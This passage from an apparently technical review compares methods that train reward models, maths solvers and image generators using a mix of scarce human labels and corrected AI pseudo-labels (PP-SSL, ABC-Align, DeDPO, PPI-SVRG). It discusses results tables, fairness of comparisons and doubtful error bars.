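| 5% (about 2,900) | 64 | 67 | 69 | 72 |
| 30% (about 17,400) | 68 | 70 | 72 | 75 |

PP-SSL with 5 percent of the labels did slightly better than labelled-only training with 30 percent. ABC-Align added another three points. With 2,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about one point, not counting variation between training runs.

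The test measures whether the model ranks existing answers correctly, not whether it writes better ones. The "human" labels in this experiment come from UltraFeedback, whose preferences are GPT-4's judgements.

For GRPO, the same model trained on school mathematics problems, generating eight answers to each. A program checked the answers to the labelled problems, while a less reliable reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1 percent of the test problems with 5 percent of the true rewards and 75.2 percent with 30 percent. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and both the ordinary loss and labelled-only training scored lower still. This suggests that ABC-Align can work when the training data change as the model does. But a program can easily check mathematics answers, so true rewards would not normally be scarce here.

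The doubly robust loss appears only in the earlier simulation with 50 labelled pairs, where ABC-Align beat it when the teacher was accurate.

### Image generators

Pham and colleagues' method, DeDPO, applies the doubly robust loss to DPO for diffusion models, which make an image by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. People labelled 1,250 pairs of images, and the outside teacher, a vision-language model called Qwen2.5-VL, chose the better image in another 3,750. The teacher's choices tended to favour coherent style and give too little weight to photorealism.

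The pairs came from two collections, Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2. Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on about 83 percent of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93 percent of the HPDv2 pairs. The students were two widely used image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The table gives PickScore, the automatic preference measure used earlier.

| Student and data | Labelled-only | Ordinary loss | DeDPO | All 5,000 human labels |
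|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| SD 1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.71 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO with a quarter of the human labels did about as well as training on all of them. On HPDv2, where the teacher made fewer mistakes, it was barely better than the ordinary loss. On two other automatic measures, DeDPO beat both direct alternatives in every comparison.

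The main results may overstate the benefit, because Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to select the 5,000 pairs in each collection and to evaluate the students. When they drew pairs from Pick-a-Pic at random, DeDPO's lead over the ordinary loss on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shrank from 0.20 to 0.06. DeDPO remained ahead by a wide margin on ImageReward, which they had not used to select pairs.

The error bars are doubtful too. The standard deviations for Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 are identical to three decimal places in 19 of 20 cases, which is very unlikely for separate experiments. Most of those for PickScore are between 0.01 and 0.02, yet DeDPO's PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 21.91 to 21.85 when the number of human labels doubled to 2,500. So differences of about 0.06 may mean little.

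Human raters provide better evidence. About 20 people compared images from the trained models without knowing which model had made them. Leaving out ties, they preferred DeDPO's images to those from the ordinary loss 57.3 percent of the time for visual quality and 54.1 percent overall (95 percent confidence interval 50.4 to 57.7). They slightly preferred the model trained on all 5,000 human labels to DeDPO. They did not compare DeDPO with labelled-only training, so their ratings don't show whether adding the AI labels helped.

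When Pham and colleagues replaced the pseudo-labels with coin tosses, using them hurt results even with the correction. DeDPO scored 21.65 and the ordinary loss 21.56, compared with 21.76 for training on labelled data alone. The variance formula predicts this when λ is fixed, here at 0.5, even though its best value is zero. They explicitly do not claim that the correction is harmless in small samples.

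Adding unlabelled pairs also hurt results eventually. With 1,250 human labels, DeDPO improved slightly up to about 39,000 unlabelled pairs and was worse at 99,000, while the ordinary loss gave its best results at about 9,000. The extra pairs came from further down the PickScore ranking, so the labelled pairs no longer represented them. Training on human labels alone also got worse as these pairs were added, so their low quality probably mattered more than the mismatch.

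### Combining the correction with an older method

Small batches add noise to training beyond that caused by having few labels. An established way to reduce it is stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG). The algorithm occasionally saves a copy of the student's parameters, $\tilde\theta$, and computes the copy's average gradient over all the labelled data, $G(\tilde\theta)$. If $g(\theta)$ is the gradient on the current small batch, each training step then uses

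$$g(\theta) - g(\tilde\theta) + G(\tilde\theta).$$

SVRG's gradient estimate has the same form as the corrected gradient, in that both subtract a reference gradient on a small batch and add its average over a larger set. SVRG computes the reference gradient from an earlier version of the student, while the corrected loss computes it from the teacher's labels. Schmutz and colleagues had noticed the resemblance, and *PPI-SVRG* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods.

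According to the theory in *PPI-SVRG*, pseudo-label quality determines how much error remains at the end of training, but not how fast training converges. A developer with a poor teacher could therefore see training progress normally and still end up with a worse student. The speed of early progress is thus a bad guide to whether the correction is working, which is a problem for experiments that stop after a few passes.

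### Did the other methods get a fair chance?

Frankel and colleagues gave every method the same optimiser, base step size and number of updates, but the methods still used different amounts of computing. In the DPO experiment, each batch had 8 labelled and 32 unlabelled pairs. ABC-Align processes the labelled pairs twice, once with each kind of label, for a total of 48. Training with the ordinary loss processes 40, and labelled-only training processes 8. The comparison between ABC-Align and the ordinary loss is therefore fairly even, but a developer could have used the computing saved by labelled-only training for larger batches or a wider search for good settings.

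A shared step size can also favour one method over another, since noisier gradients often need smaller steps. ABC-Align's weights were tuned with AdaGrad in the simulation and the DPO experiment. PP-SSL was also designed to use AdaGrad, but its λ was tuned with ordinary gradient descent, which may explain some of the gap between the two methods.

Pham and colleagues describe the correction as the only difference between DeDPO and the ordinary loss, but their code also changes the weight on the pseudo-labels. The ordinary loss adds the whole of $L_N^f(\theta)$ to $L_n(\theta)$, while DeDPO uses the corrected loss with $\lambda = 0.5$, which halves the weight on the unlabelled pairs. Testing the ordinary loss with the same lower weight would have shown how much of the gain came from giving the teacher's labels less weight.

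None of the 2026 experiments tested using the human labels to improve the AI judge instead. With 3,900 labelled pairs, Frankel and colleagues could have fine-tuned the small reward models or adjusted for their bias toward long answers. This is worth testing because calibrating the teacher can work as well as the best λ when estimating an average.

The self-training experiment by Pham and colleagues comes close to such a test because its teacher had learned from the human labels. Switching to this teacher without a correction raised PickScore by about 40 percent as much as correcting the vision-language model did.

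The need for validation data is also easy to overlook. PP-SSL and ABC-Align adjust their weights during training without a validation set, but a developer still needs one to choose the step size and decide when to stop. Schmutz and colleagues used a tenth of the labels, a realistic amount, to decide when to stop. With 4,000 labels, that leaves 400 for validation, and an accuracy of 85 percent measured on 400 images has a standard error of 1.8 points. That is too few images to choose between values of λ whose accuracies differ by one point.

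Zhu and colleagues had 5,000 validation images, over four times the number of training labels in their smallest ImageNet100 experiment. They used these images both to compare schedules and to report results. Their tables have no error bars, and Frankel and colleagues describe error bars only for the simulation.

### Which method won, and when

The table lists the leading method in the main comparisons. "Tie" means that the difference is too small to interpret.

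| Task | True labels | Teacher | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 1/24 or 1/16 of the data | Poor | Corrected loss, narrowly |
| Object detection | 1/4 of the data | Better | Ordinary loss |
| Small ImageNet100 | 100 to 10,000 | Trained on the same labels | Tie between ordinary and corrected |
| Image preferences | 1,250 | 83% agreement | Corrected loss |
| Image preferences | 1,250 | 93% agreement | Tie on PickScore |
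| Image preferences | 1,250 | Coin tosses | Labelled-only |
| Reward model | About 800 to 7,800 | 80–95% agreement | ABC-Align |
| Reward model | About 3,900 | 66–82% agreement | ABC-Align, then PP-SSL |

The correction was most useful when the teacher was informative but made consistent errors. When the teacher was very accurate, there was little to correct, and the ordinary loss did about as well. Training on labelled data alone clearly did best only when the pseudo-labels were worthless and λ was fixed.

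Pham and colleagues varied the number of human labels from 100 to 1,250. DeDPO's lead over the ordinary loss was smallest with 100 labels, because so few examples give only a rough estimate of the teacher's errors. ABC-Align, however, had its largest lead over the other methods at that size, where it could rely more on the teacher and less on the rough estimate.
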